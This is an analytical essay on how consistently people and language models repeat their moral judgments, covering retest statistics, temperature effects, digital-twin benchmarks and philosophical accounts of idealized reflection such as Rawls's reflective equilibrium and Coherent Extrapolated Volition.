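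The 26-in-30 figure may overstate the inconsistency, because changing the preferred option in one pair is enough to alter the overall pattern. Seven categories make 21 pairs, so if each pair had only a 9% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 86% of the patterns would still change. But some of the reversals were severe. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

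When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, much like most people. For the three models whose individual results they compared, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. The researchers note that people show similar reversals when the framing or order of moral choices changes, but their study did not give people the same pairs in both orders.

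## Are the human and model figures measuring the same thing?

The human and model figures are not comparable enough to show whether people or models are more consistent. On a common scale, the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested contradicted themselves about 3% to 9% of the time. People did so 14% of the time on sacrificial dilemmas and about 20% of the time when choosing between a contested pair of kidney patients. But the people and the models answered different questions in different formats, and the models' figures depend on the temperature setting the researchers chose.

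### Putting the figures on one scale

The self-disagreement rate is the chance that a person or model gives two different answers to the same question. It is the best measure for comparing people and models because it doesn't depend on how many times researchers repeat the question.

For the models, van Nuenen and Sachdeva reported how often three runs failed to agree. When only two verdicts are in play, that is 1.5 times the self-disagreement rate, so the chance that two runs differ is two thirds of the published rate:

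GPT-4.1: 3.9% × 2/3 = 2.6%

DeepSeek V3: 13.4% × 2/3 = 8.9%

The result is slightly too low if a model gave three different verdicts on the same post, because then all three pairs of runs differ instead of two. That happened on 40 of the 2,939 posts. Even if all 40 cases came from DeepSeek V3, its rate would rise only to 9.4%.

The kidney studies need a different conversion. Someone with a stability of *s* has a self-disagreement rate of 2*s*(1 − *s*). On the first contested pair in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, average stability was 85.8%, which gives 24%. That is too high, because participants differed a lot (the standard deviation was 14.1 percentage points) and the formula isn't a straight line. The average of *s*² equals the squared mean plus the variance, so:

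average self-disagreement = 2 × (mean − mean² − variance) = 2 × (0.858 − 0.736 − 0.020) = 20%

This figure is slightly too low because the formula also pairs each answer with itself. With 10 to 20 answers per person, the corrected figure is 21% to 23%.

The 14% from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong needs no conversion, because they compared two answers directly.

| Respondents and questions | Published figure | Chance that two answers differ |
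|---|---|---|
| People, lopsided kidney pair | 99.0% stability | 1.7% |
| People, contested kidney pair | 85.8% stability | 20% |
| People, six sacrificial dilemmas | 14% reversals | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, forum posts | 3.9% without three matching verdicts | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, forum posts | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, forum posts | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, forum posts | 13.4% | 8.9% |

The rows still don't measure quite the same thing. The models chose among five verdicts, and any change of verdict counted. The dilemma study didn't count moves onto or off the midpoint; if it had, people's rate would be 25%. Many of the models' changes were not from blaming the narrator to clearing them or the reverse, so the models' reversal rates were lower than the table's figures.

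### Why the lower figures don't show that models are steadier

The kidney rows come from the same people, yet one rate is about 12 times the other. The models' rates fall between the two, so the difficulty of the forum posts could explain the whole gap. If people found 5% of the posts as close as the contested kidney pair and the rest as easy as the lopsided one, their self-disagreement rate would equal GPT-4.1's. If the share of close posts were 39%, it would equal DeepSeek V3's. The true share is unknown because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not retest people on the posts. Many of the quarrels were probably easy to judge, since more than half of the models' verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the least likely to flip.

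The human studies also disguised their repeated questions, whereas the models received identical text each time. People's figures may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to how a question is presented, which the models' figures leave out. The closest model figure is the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after surface edits, but it compares one new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones.

Temperature could matter even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set it to 0.4, and many other studies use 1. Suppose each post has two plausible verdicts and a single sampled token decides between them. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 would multiply the log-odds of the favored verdict by 0.4, so a 95% chance of giving it would fall to about 76%, but a 50% chance would not change.

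The effect on a model's overall self-disagreement rate depends on how its disagreements are spread across posts. If DeepSeek V3 were evenly split on some posts and certain about all the others, its rate would stay at 8.9%. If it had the same small chance of an odd verdict on every post, the rate would rise to about 35%. For GPT-4.1, the range is 2.6% to 26%. Both ranges include the human figures of 14% and 20%, so a different setting could have reversed the apparent ranking.

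In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how temperature affected two OpenAI models used as graders. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly chose the better of two answers to 29 tasks, two of them about ethics. At a temperature of 1, their choices differed from their own majority choice 13.3% and 13.9% of the time. At zero, those rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The test at zero used ten runs instead of 50, which slightly understates the models' inconsistency, but not by enough to explain GPT-4o-mini's drop.

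A more consistent verdict isn't necessarily better. If a single token decides the verdict, a model that picks the worse option in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 will pick it in almost every run at a temperature of zero. Researchers could make people look just as consistent by asking each participant 20 times and recording only the most common answer.

Lowering the temperature reduces inconsistency more for some models than for others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each at a temperature of zero. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts, which is the same as the self-disagreement rate. It was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were judging the quality of answers, and the rates might be different for moral questions.

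### Differences between people and models

A person who answers the same question again a week later may be tired or may have read something relevant, and either could change the answer. They may also remember their first answer and repeat it. Tiredness and new experiences tend to make people's answers less consistent, while memory tends to make them more consistent. Researchers can't erase a participant's memory of the first answer to measure how much each contributes.

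A model run in a fresh conversation has none of these influences. Its answers vary because of sampling and small numerical differences in the computation. However, a server can produce an effect like memory by storing a response and returning it when the same request arrives again, in which case the second answer isn't a new judgment. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent this and therefore treats the measured flip rates as minimums.

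The retest correlation runs into a different problem, because it needs many respondents. In its simplest form, it is:

*r* = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance within each respondent)

As with the transplant dilemma, the correlation can be low simply because respondents' usual scores are close together.

With only one model, there is no variance between respondents, so the retest correlation has no meaning. Researchers could calculate one across several models, or successive versions of the same model, but it would partly measure how different those models are. Companies train models on much of the same text, so the models' usual answers may be more alike than people's. If they are, the correlation could be low even if each model hardly ever changes its answer.

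Ye and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a psychological quality means the same thing in a model as in a person, which they call *construct equivalence*. Two respondents can have the same self-disagreement rate for different reasons. One may weigh a hard case differently each time, while the other may draw its answers from a fixed set of probabilities.

### Published comparisons that mix measures

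Several papers compare models with people but use a different measure for each group. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe models' moral reasoning as having "near-robotic" consistency. They gave 13 models six dilemmas and had other models sort the reasoning into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model. This statistic measures how far scores reflect lasting differences between respondents. They write that the values for people "typically fall well below 0.60".

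The human value of 0.60 appears in a figure caption without a citation. The limitations section mentions "the human ICC studies we cite", but the reference list contains none. The closest entry is the Moral Machine experiment, in which people judged whom a self-driving car should spare. Readers therefore can't check who was studied to get the 0.60, or what those people did.

Even with a proper source, the comparison wouldn't be relevant to retesting, because Kasat and colleagues measured similarity across different dilemmas. Someone who always appeals to rules in dilemmas about promises and to universal principles in dilemmas about life would score low on that measure, yet would be perfectly consistent when retested. The stages also describe a model's reasoning, not its verdicts, which varied between dilemmas. The models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley problem and nearly always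 followed it in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. The statistical method is also a problem, because the appendix treats the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters, which produces one coefficient for the whole group, not one for each model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, concluded the opposite, that people are much steadier than models. They gave 60 people personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and found retest correlations from 0.716 to 0.931. They also ran four models 100 times each and calculated the variance of each model's scores. They judged the models less stable because the models' scores varied, while the variance of an individual person's scores supposedly "approached zero".

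A high retest correlation doesn't mean that people's scores barely move. If the spread of scores is the same on both occasions, the variance within a person is:

variance within a person = (1 − *r*) × total variance

Wang and colleagues' results section doesn't give the total variance, but another study of the same questionnaire provides a rough substitute. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, students' extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 points per item. Over the 12 extraversion items, that becomes 8.64 points, or a variance of about 75. Wang and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.889 for extraversion, so the variance within a person would be about 0.111 × 75, or 8.3. The same calculation for two other traits gives:

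| Trait | People (estimated) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | ChatGLM3-6B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| Agreeableness | 7.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 8.9 |

On these estimates, GPT-4o and DeepSeek varied less than people on all three traits, and only Llama varied more on all three. The estimates are rough because they combine correlations from China with the spread of scores from Japan.

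The comparison may also make the models look more consistent than they are. Wang and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process, which can reduce variation between runs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also averaged 57 and 58 out of 60 for agreeableness, so their scores had little room to vary. The study therefore doesn't establish whether people or models are more consistent.

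In the study of graders, Yagubyan reports the models' 86% consistency alongside an 81% agreement rate among human graders from earlier research. The 86% is how often a model matched its own majority verdict, while the 81% is how often different people agreed with each other. A closer comparison for the human figure is the 76% of tasks on which the two models' majority verdicts matched. Yagubyan also reports this figure and notes that it is below the human one.

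Even the gap between 86% and 81% mostly disappears on a common scale. The paper's confidence intervals imply that the models' flip rates varied across tasks with a standard deviation of about 16 or 17 percentage points. Leaving ties aside, the formula from the kidney pair then implies that two runs of the same model disagreed about 18% of the time and agreed about 82% of the time. Yagubyan acknowledges that no people graded the same answers, so differences in difficulty could still explain any gap in either direction.

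### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give people and models the same questions and answer options. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is a good starting point because it showed participants six pairs of patients twice in every session. Disagreement between two answers in the same session reflects momentary noise. If answers from different sessions disagree more often, the extra disagreement reflects changes over the intervening days. Researchers could test the models on the same schedule, which would also reveal whether a company had changed the system between sessions.

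That study also included pairs with an obvious answer to check attention. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life, while the second would gain none and was certain to reject the transplant. Choosing the second patient is almost surely a slip, so pairs like this could give a rough error rate for both people and models.

Using the same questions does not ensure equal difficulty, because a case that divides people may be lopsided for a model. Researchers might try to match cases by how strongly each respondent prefers one patient, estimated from Bradley-Terry scores. But the difference between two scores reflects the strength of that preference relative to the respondent's noise. If a single token decides the verdict, doubling an AI model's temperature halves every difference, so every case looks twice as close. Matching on those differences would therefore guarantee similar consistency,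 whatever the respondents were like. It would be better to ask respondents separately how much better one option is, then compare those who gave similar ratings. This still assumes that people and models use the rating scale in the same way.

People and models would also both need to answer each question enough times, perhaps ten or more. The number of repeats can differ between the two groups if researchers measure how often pairs of answers disagree. But it has to be the same if they count the questions on which a respondent ever gave different answers, because, as Ayyagari points out, more of these questions turn up when each one is repeated more times.

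Researchers should disguise the repeated questions in the same way for people and models, by changing names and swapping options. To approximate human memory, they could add a condition in which they give the model its earlier answers mixed in with many unrelated ones. They should also test several temperatures, including the one people would use in practice. A hospital committee that plans to take the majority verdict of 11 runs needs to know how often a second set of 11 would reverse it. In that case, the fair human comparison would be the majority of 11 answers from one person.

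An average for people is a poor standard for a single model. On the contested kidney pairs, some participants made the same choice every time and others split their answers evenly. A model could vary less than the average participant but more than many individuals, so the results should show where it falls among the individual scores.

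## How is human retest consistency already used to score models?

Researchers already use people's retest consistency to grade *digital twins*, language models that imitate particular individuals. They give a model a lot of information about a real person, ask it to answer survey questions as that person would, and check its predictions against the person's own answers. Because people don't always repeat their answers, the researchers divide the model's success rate by the person's. They call the result *normalized accuracy*:

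normalized accuracy = share of the person's answers that the model predicts / share of those answers that the person repeats

If a participant repeats 80 of 100 answers two weeks later, and a model predicts 68 of the original 100, the model's normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the measure well known in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and retook it two weeks later. In the 2024 version of the paper, models given the interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own on the retest. *Identity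 from the Outside* (2026) points out that this 85% is a ratio, so the models got less than 85% of the answers right.

The current version drops 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. It gives a normalized accuracy of 83% for GPT-4o and 88% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, or 92% when Opus is also given the participant's other survey answers. For clarity, the main text now reports raw figures instead. With both the interview and the other survey answers, Opus predicted 72.8% of answers, while people repeated 79.5% of them.

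### How little a model needs to know to score well

A predictor that gives everyone the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, a normalized accuracy of about 75%. GPT-4o with the interviews was right 65.6% of the time. Its 83% sounds close to human performance, but it had covered less than a third of the distance from that crude guess to people's own consistency:

(65.6 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 31%

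On the same calculation, Opus with both interviews and surveys had covered 67%.

The way researchers average the ratio can also mislead. On a personality questionnaire, Opus's predictions correlated 0.86 with people's scores, and people's scores correlated 0.95 with their own two weeks later. Yet the average normalized score was 1.00, as if the model had predicted people's scores as well as people reproduced them. Park and colleagues calculate the ratio for each person before averaging, so a few people with very inconsistent answers can have huge ratios that pull up the average.

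A second project, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred questions. The researchers held back 88 other questions to test the twins, and asked people those questions again at least two weeks later. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, about 88% of people's own retest accuracy of 81.72%.

These percentages include partial credit. When a question has a numerical scale, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale. Predicting 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale therefore earns 83%. Even random answers do fairly well on this measure. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared several ways of predicting their answers:

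| What the predictor knew | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the original survey | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues did not retest people on the new questions. If people had repeated their answers at the earlier rate of 81.72%, random answers would have a normalized accuracy of 77%, and a model given no information about the person it was imitating would have 90%. The correlations are more informative because they show whether the twins' answers distinguish one person from another, which they mostly don't.

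Other models have done no better on the original test. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tried six models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they could be due to chance.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. They found that twins can reproduce an average human result while revealing little about which individuals differ from it. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged but assign each prediction to the wrong person. A twin whose ratings are always two points too high looks inaccurate, but researchers can subtract the two points. Wang and colleagues conclude that resembling people is neither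 necessary nor sufficient for replacing them in research. A hospital committee could have the same problem with a model that correctly predicts how a vote will split but gets most members' votes wrong.

### How much of the material is moral?

Very little of the Twin-2K-500 test concerns morality. Of the 88 held-out questions, 40 were about whether participants would buy a product at a given price, and many of the others tested for well-known errors of reasoning. One of the questions closest to morality is about taking a vaccine. It measures omission bias, the preference for not acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but in five of the models Zhang and Ma tested, only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused it. Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, so whether models show more or less of this bias than people seems to depend on the question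 or the model.

The General Social Survey has more moral content, including questions on abortion, suicide and the death penalty. Park and colleagues report results separately for 30 questions on social and moral attitudes. They also report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy, 30 social and moral questions | Accuracy as a share of people's | Kappa | Kappa as a share of people's |
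|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 79% | 100% | 0.62 | 100% |
| Opus with interview and survey | 69% | 87% | 0.40 | 65% |
| Opus with survey only | 68% | 86% | 0.37 | 60% |
| Opus with interview only | 65% | 82% | 0.27 | 44% |
| Opus with demographics only | 61% | 77% | 0.16 | 26% |

With only the interview, Opus does 82% as well as people on the usual measure but 44% as well on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

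GPT-4o's results on single questions also give a rough idea of how consistent people are about real moral controversies. GPT-4o correctly predicted 79% of answers on whether abortion should be legal for any reason, and its normalized accuracy was 88%. Dividing 79 by 88 implies that people repeated their own answers about 90% of the time. The same calculation for the death penalty gives 87%. People therefore changed their answers to these questions about as often as they reversed their judgments on sacrificial dilemmas, or slightly less often, even though many had presumably thought about abortion and the death penalty before.

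Interviewees stated their answers to only 1% of the social and moral questions, and stated or implied them for 24%. The model had to infer the rest from other information, often the person's politics. For example, it might predict someone's view of the death penalty from a remark about being "very liberal or progressive". Across 92 political and social questions, the simulated answers had an average correlation with ideology of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for people's own answers. Guessing from politics works for many people, but it can fail for someone like the interviewee who identified as a Republican and supported abortion rights.

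### Why people's consistency is not an upper limit

A model's normalized accuracy can exceed 100%, even though that looks like the best possible score, because a model can predict people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. Suppose a person answers "should" with probability 0.86 each time, independently of earlier answers. They repeat their answer 76% of the time, but a model that always predicts "should" is right 86% of the time.

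A predictor that always predicts "should" is right 86% of the time. Dividing by the person's retest consistency of 76% gives it a normalized accuracy of 113%. The person's consistency is lower than the predictor's accuracy because a retest compares two answers that can both vary, while the predictor's answer is fixed.

| Probability of the usual answer | Person repeats their answer | Best predictor is right | Best predictor's normalized accuracy |
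|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | 60% | 115% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 75% | 120% |
| 0.86 | 76% | 86% | 113% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 95% | 105% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 101% |

Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%. GPT-4o scored 102% on people's marital status and 105% on whether they had a supervisor at work. People's circumstances probably changed less in two weeks than their survey answers did, and a participant's wrong click doesn't affect the predictions of a model that has read a long interview.

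The 52 yes-or-no questions in the study by Park and colleagues show how much room there might be above the human figure. People repeated 88.4% of those answers. Suppose that some people never change their answers and the rest guess at random. Nobody can predict the guesses, so the best possible accuracy is also 88.4%. If everyone is instead equally consistent on every question, the probability *p* of their usual answer must satisfy:

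1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.884, so *p* = 0.938

The best possible accuracy is then 93.8%. Opus with both interviews and surveys reached 83.8%, which is 95% of people's retest rate but could be as little as 89% of the best possible accuracy.

That calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answers. If they do, the retest rate can be too high to serve as a limit. Someone who picks between two answers at random and then repeats the choice from memory is perfectly consistent, but no model could predict that choice more than half the time. Park and colleagues argue that their benchmark is demanding, partly for this reason. Their participants' two-week consistency was higher than earlier estimates of the survey's reliability on 108 of 131 questions, and they suggest memory as one explanation. They may be right that the benchmark is hard to reach, but its difficulty doesn't make it the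 limit on a model's accuracy.

Correlations have a similar limit. If each answer is a stable view plus fresh random noise, the retest correlation *r* is the share of the variance that comes from the stable view. A model that knew everyone's stable view exactly would still be predicting noisy answers, so its correlation with them would be:

highest possible correlation = √*r*

For the sacrificial dilemmas, where *r* averaged .66, the limit is about .81. A researcher who treated .66 as the ceiling would conclude that a model scoring .81 had exceeded it by 23%.

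Spearman's correction, a standard remedy in psychology, divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Park and colleagues apply it to questions with ordered answers, where Opus's predictions correlated 0.64 with people's answers, and people's answers correlated 0.76 with their own answers on retest. Opus hardly varied between runs, so nearly all of the correction comes from people's inconsistency, and the corrected value is 0.74. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 would have given 0.84, which makes the model look considerably better.

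### What the score rewards

The study also ran the simulations twice, which allows a rare comparison of how consistently people and models answer the same questions. Opus gave the same answer both times on 95% to 96% of the questions, while the 200 people it was imitating repeated 80% of theirs. GPT-4o, tested on 100 participants, repeated 79% of its answers, compared with 81% for the people. Opus would easily meet a human-level standard for consistency, and GPT-4o would narrowly miss it. But when given only the interviews, Opus predicted just 69% of people's answers correctly, so it would repeat most of its mistakes.

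Unlike a consistency score, normalized accuracy checks a model's answers against a person's. But the person's answers come from one sitting and can reflect careless clicks or passing moods. Given interviews and surveys, Opus predicted 72.8% of answers from the first session, which was also the source of the person's other answers it had received, but 70.7% of answers from the second. With demographics alone, its accuracy was about 60% for both. Detailed information may therefore help partly because it reflects how a person happened to be answering that day.

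The score can penalize a model for reasoning better than the person it imitates. In one Twin-2K-500 task, participants repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will occur, and the best strategy is to always choose the more likely one. All the models Zhang and Ma tested did this, compared with 30% of people. Those twins were inaccurate imitations, although most of the people would presumably want to switch to the better strategy if someone explained it to them.

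Normalized accuracy therefore suits a model meant to predict people's survey answers. It does not measure how well the model predicts what they would say after reflection, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose the person who answers "should" 86% of the time would settle on "should not" after a month of careful thought. A model that always predicts "should" scores 113% but is always wrong about the person's considered judgment. A model that always predicts "should not" is right about that judgment but matches the person's survey answers only 14% of the time and scores 18%.

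## Which human inconsistencies would idealized reflection remove?

Idealized reflection would remove careless mistakes and the effects of passing moods, and it would probably settle some close cases. It might not settle all of them, because two options can be equally good or too different to rank, and people who reflect on the same question in different ways may reach different conclusions.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

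People contradict themselves on moral questions for at least four reasons. The cause may be a *lapse*, a mistake they would correct as soon as someone pointed it out, such as misreading a number. It may be an *incidental influence*, such as tiredness, which affects their judgment although they wouldn't count it as a reason. The question may be a close case, or they may have reasoned their way to a different answer.

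A retest can't tell these apart. Take Contested 2 from the kidney study, which sets patient A (10 years of life gained, one dependent, 5 years waiting) against patient B (20 years gained, no dependents, 3 years waiting). Imagine a hospital committee member with the same weights as the imaginary participant earlier: 0.2 points per year of life, 1 per dependent and 0.3 per year of waiting. She chooses patient B. A week later she chooses patient A, and any of these four things could have happened:

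| Reason for the second answer | What changed | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First answer) | | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Lapse | She misreads patient A's gain as 20 years | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Incidental influence | She has just spent hours in a waiting room, and counts each year of waiting as 0.6 points | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Close case | She counts a year of life as 0.15 points, which feels as reasonable to her as 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
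| Reasoned change | An argument persuades her that counting years of life is unfair to older patients, so she lowers the weight to 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

If someone explained to her what had happened, she would withdraw the answer that came from a misread number, and probably the one that came from her afternoon in the waiting room. She would stand by the answer that came from an argument. About the close case, she might say that she could have gone either way. With her other weights fixed, the patients tie when a year of life is worth *w* points:

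10*w* + 1 + 1.5 = 20*w* + 0.9, so *w* = 0.16

Her choice therefore depends on which side of 0.16 she lands, and she may have no view that precise.

The four kinds of inconsistency overlap. Her long wait changed her choice only because the two patients' scores were close. In the lopsided pair, doubling the weight on waiting would have increased patient A's lead. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments, describes a similar pattern for question order, which changes people's answers to borderline scenarios but leaves some other judgments unchanged.

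Evidence for other incidental influences is weaker. In one experiment, researchers hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and some participants then condemned a student who had done nothing wrong. But the same survey finds signs of severe publication bias in research on disgust and cleanliness, and several direct replications failed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, alcohol and bad smells as possible causes of reversals, but cite conflicting evidence on all three and tested none of them.

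### What each account of idealization would correct

Philosophers have idealized moral judgment either by selecting the judgments that people make under good conditions or by imagining a better judge. John Rawls began with selection in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he looked for principles that would match the *considered judgments* of competent people. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts, listens to new arguments and can imagine what each outcome means to the people it affects. A judgment counts as considered only if the judge has looked into the case carefully, has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, and feels certain of it.

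Rawls also required the judgment to be stable, with evidence that competent judges had reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. This requirement, which has to hold only "by and large", covers both disagreement between judges and changes from one day to the next. He justifies it only by disagreement between people, which he thinks makes confidence in a judgment unreasonable. Rawls excludes hypothetical cases and prefers to avoid especially difficult ones, so the dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used would not have qualified however consistently people answered them.

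Rawls's later work relied less on selecting judgments and more on revising them. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), a revised edition of his 1971 book, excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, or when they are upset, frightened or likely to benefit, but no longer includes stability as a separate requirement. People then compare their remaining judgments with rival principles and the arguments for them, revising or keeping those judgments until they reach what he calls *reflective equilibrium*.

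*Ideal observer* theory ties moral claims to how an idealized judge would react. Kawall calls Roderick Firth's 1952 paper perhaps the best-known explicit defense of the theory. Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them vividly at once, and has no personal stake or passion that could bias the reaction. Michael Smith, in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, asks what people would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating correctly.

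*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would start from actual people and aim for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Correcting that belief removes a lapse. In another, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, so Yudkowsky's method would discount the decision.

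| Account | Lapses | Incidental influences | Close cases | Reasoned changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls, 1951 | Excludes careless judgments | Excludes fear and self-interest, and expects judges to allow for their biases | Sets hard cases aside, then applies principles to them | Lets a good principle overturn a judgment |
| Rawls, reflective equilibrium | Leaves room to correct distorted judgments | Discards judgments people make when upset or frightened | Discards hesitant judgments, but principles may settle the case | Continues them until judgments and principles fit |
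| Firth | Removes factual mistakes | Removes bias and passion | Settles them if ideal observers would react the same way | Leaves no new facts to prompt one |
| Smith | Removes false beliefs | Removes failures of deliberation | Settles them if fully rational people would agree | Assumes that deliberation is complete |
| Yudkowsky | Corrects them with more knowledge | Removes influences that people would disown | Leaves options open if the result is unpredictable | Tries to predict them |

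The accounts agree most about removing lapses. They also agree that incidental influences should be removed, but deciding which influences are incidental can require a moral judgment. If the committee member favors a patient after hearing a vivid description of the patient's suffering, the description may have distorted her judgment or helped her see something important. Actual reflection also may not remove such influences. In the experiment with philosophers, making people pause and consider other descriptions of a case did not reduce order effects.

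Reasoned changes should continue until no good argument would still change the person's mind. This can make people less consistent for a while. Someone halfway through a serious rethink may reverse several judgments, while someone who has never thought about the question repeats the same answer.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two problems that could remain in the extrapolated result. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. If two independent extrapolations each had that chance, they would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). *Muddle* means the result contradicts itself, as when a person wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. A committee that would regret choosing either patient is also muddled, even if it would make the same choice every time.

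Extrapolating a person's choices through idealized reflection can reduce uncertainty about them or increase it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into a huge number of other decisions.

### Are unstable judgments useless as evidence?

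Moral philosophers often test theories against judgments about cases, much as scientists test theories against observations. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that judgments that change for no reason undermine this method. If someone switches between incompatible judgments like this, and there is no independent way to tell which one is right, neither deserves trust.

They compare this inconsistency to a dispute between two equally competent people. Many philosophers think such disputes should make both sides less confident. When one person gives both answers, it is even harder to dismiss either as coming from a worse judge. The problem extends to practical ethics. If a bioethicist would give the last ventilator to a different patient a few days later, with no new information, it is hard to see why anyone should trust today's recommendation.

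This argument shows that one unreasoned answer to a contested question is weak evidence. Repeated answers can still be useful, as repeated measurements are. Suppose someone gives the right answer 86% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of five answers will then be right about 98% of the time. But if the person gives the wrong answer 86% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

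A defender of the method could instead keep only the stable judgments. Almost half of the participants in the dilemma study never reversed a judgment, so many judgments would remain. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the reply that this much stability might be enough. As with measurement error, they answer that the standard depends on how serious the mistakes would be, and lives depend on some moral judgments.

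A strict filter for stability has a different cost, which is clear from the kidney data. If researchers kept only pairs with an average stability of at least 95%, they would keep all three lopsided pairs from the second study by Boerstler and colleagues and discard all three contested ones. The lopsided pairs say little about which moral theory is right, because very different theories agree on them:

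| Rule for allocating the kidney | Choice in the lopsided pair | Choice in Contested 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most years of life gained | A | B |
| Longest wait | A | A |
| Most dependents | A | A |

The first rule differs from the others only on the contested pair, which is also the pair a committee would want advice about. Selecting judgments for stability would also keep prejudices that people hold consistently.

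*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* answers part of this objection. Rawls sets hard cases aside only at the start. He uses the stable judgments to find principles, then tests whether those principles can resolve contested cases in a way that nearly all competent judges accept after discussion. A principle can also overturn a considered judgment if people decide on reflection that the judgment was wrong. For example, someone may stop blaming another person for a trait after accepting that people aren't responsible for traits they could not have chosen to change.

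Whether this works for kidneys depends on how precisely the easy cases determine the weights. The committee member's choice in the lopsided pair fits a weight of 0.2 or 0.15 points per year of life equally well, but those weights give opposite answers on Contested 2. Rawls recognizes the difficulty in *A Theory of Justice*, where he calls the assignment of weights "an essential and not a minor part" of a conception of justice.

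Rawls suggests avoiding some of the weighing between principles by ranking them in strict order, so that a lower one matters only after people have satisfied those above it. A committee that put waiting time first would choose patient A in Contested 2 every time. But it would also choose a patient who had waited one day longer over one who would gain an extra decade of life. Rawls accepts that a strict order generally can't be exactly right, but thinks it can be a useful approximation in special conditions. The filter therefore keeps unreliable judgments out of the starting data, but the contested cases still need further argument, which may not end in agreement.

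### When neither option is better

Some close cases may have no single right answer for reflection to find. The simplest example is a tie. With the committee member's original weights, patients A and B would both score 4.9 if A stood to gain 12 years of life instead of 10. In his 1951 paper, Rawls recommends settling equal claims to something indivisible by an arbitrary but impartial method, such as giving it to whoever draws the highest card.

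A committee that followed this advice could choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday without changing its mind, because it would judge their claims equal both times. In a survey, letting people answer "either" would remove this kind of inconsistency.

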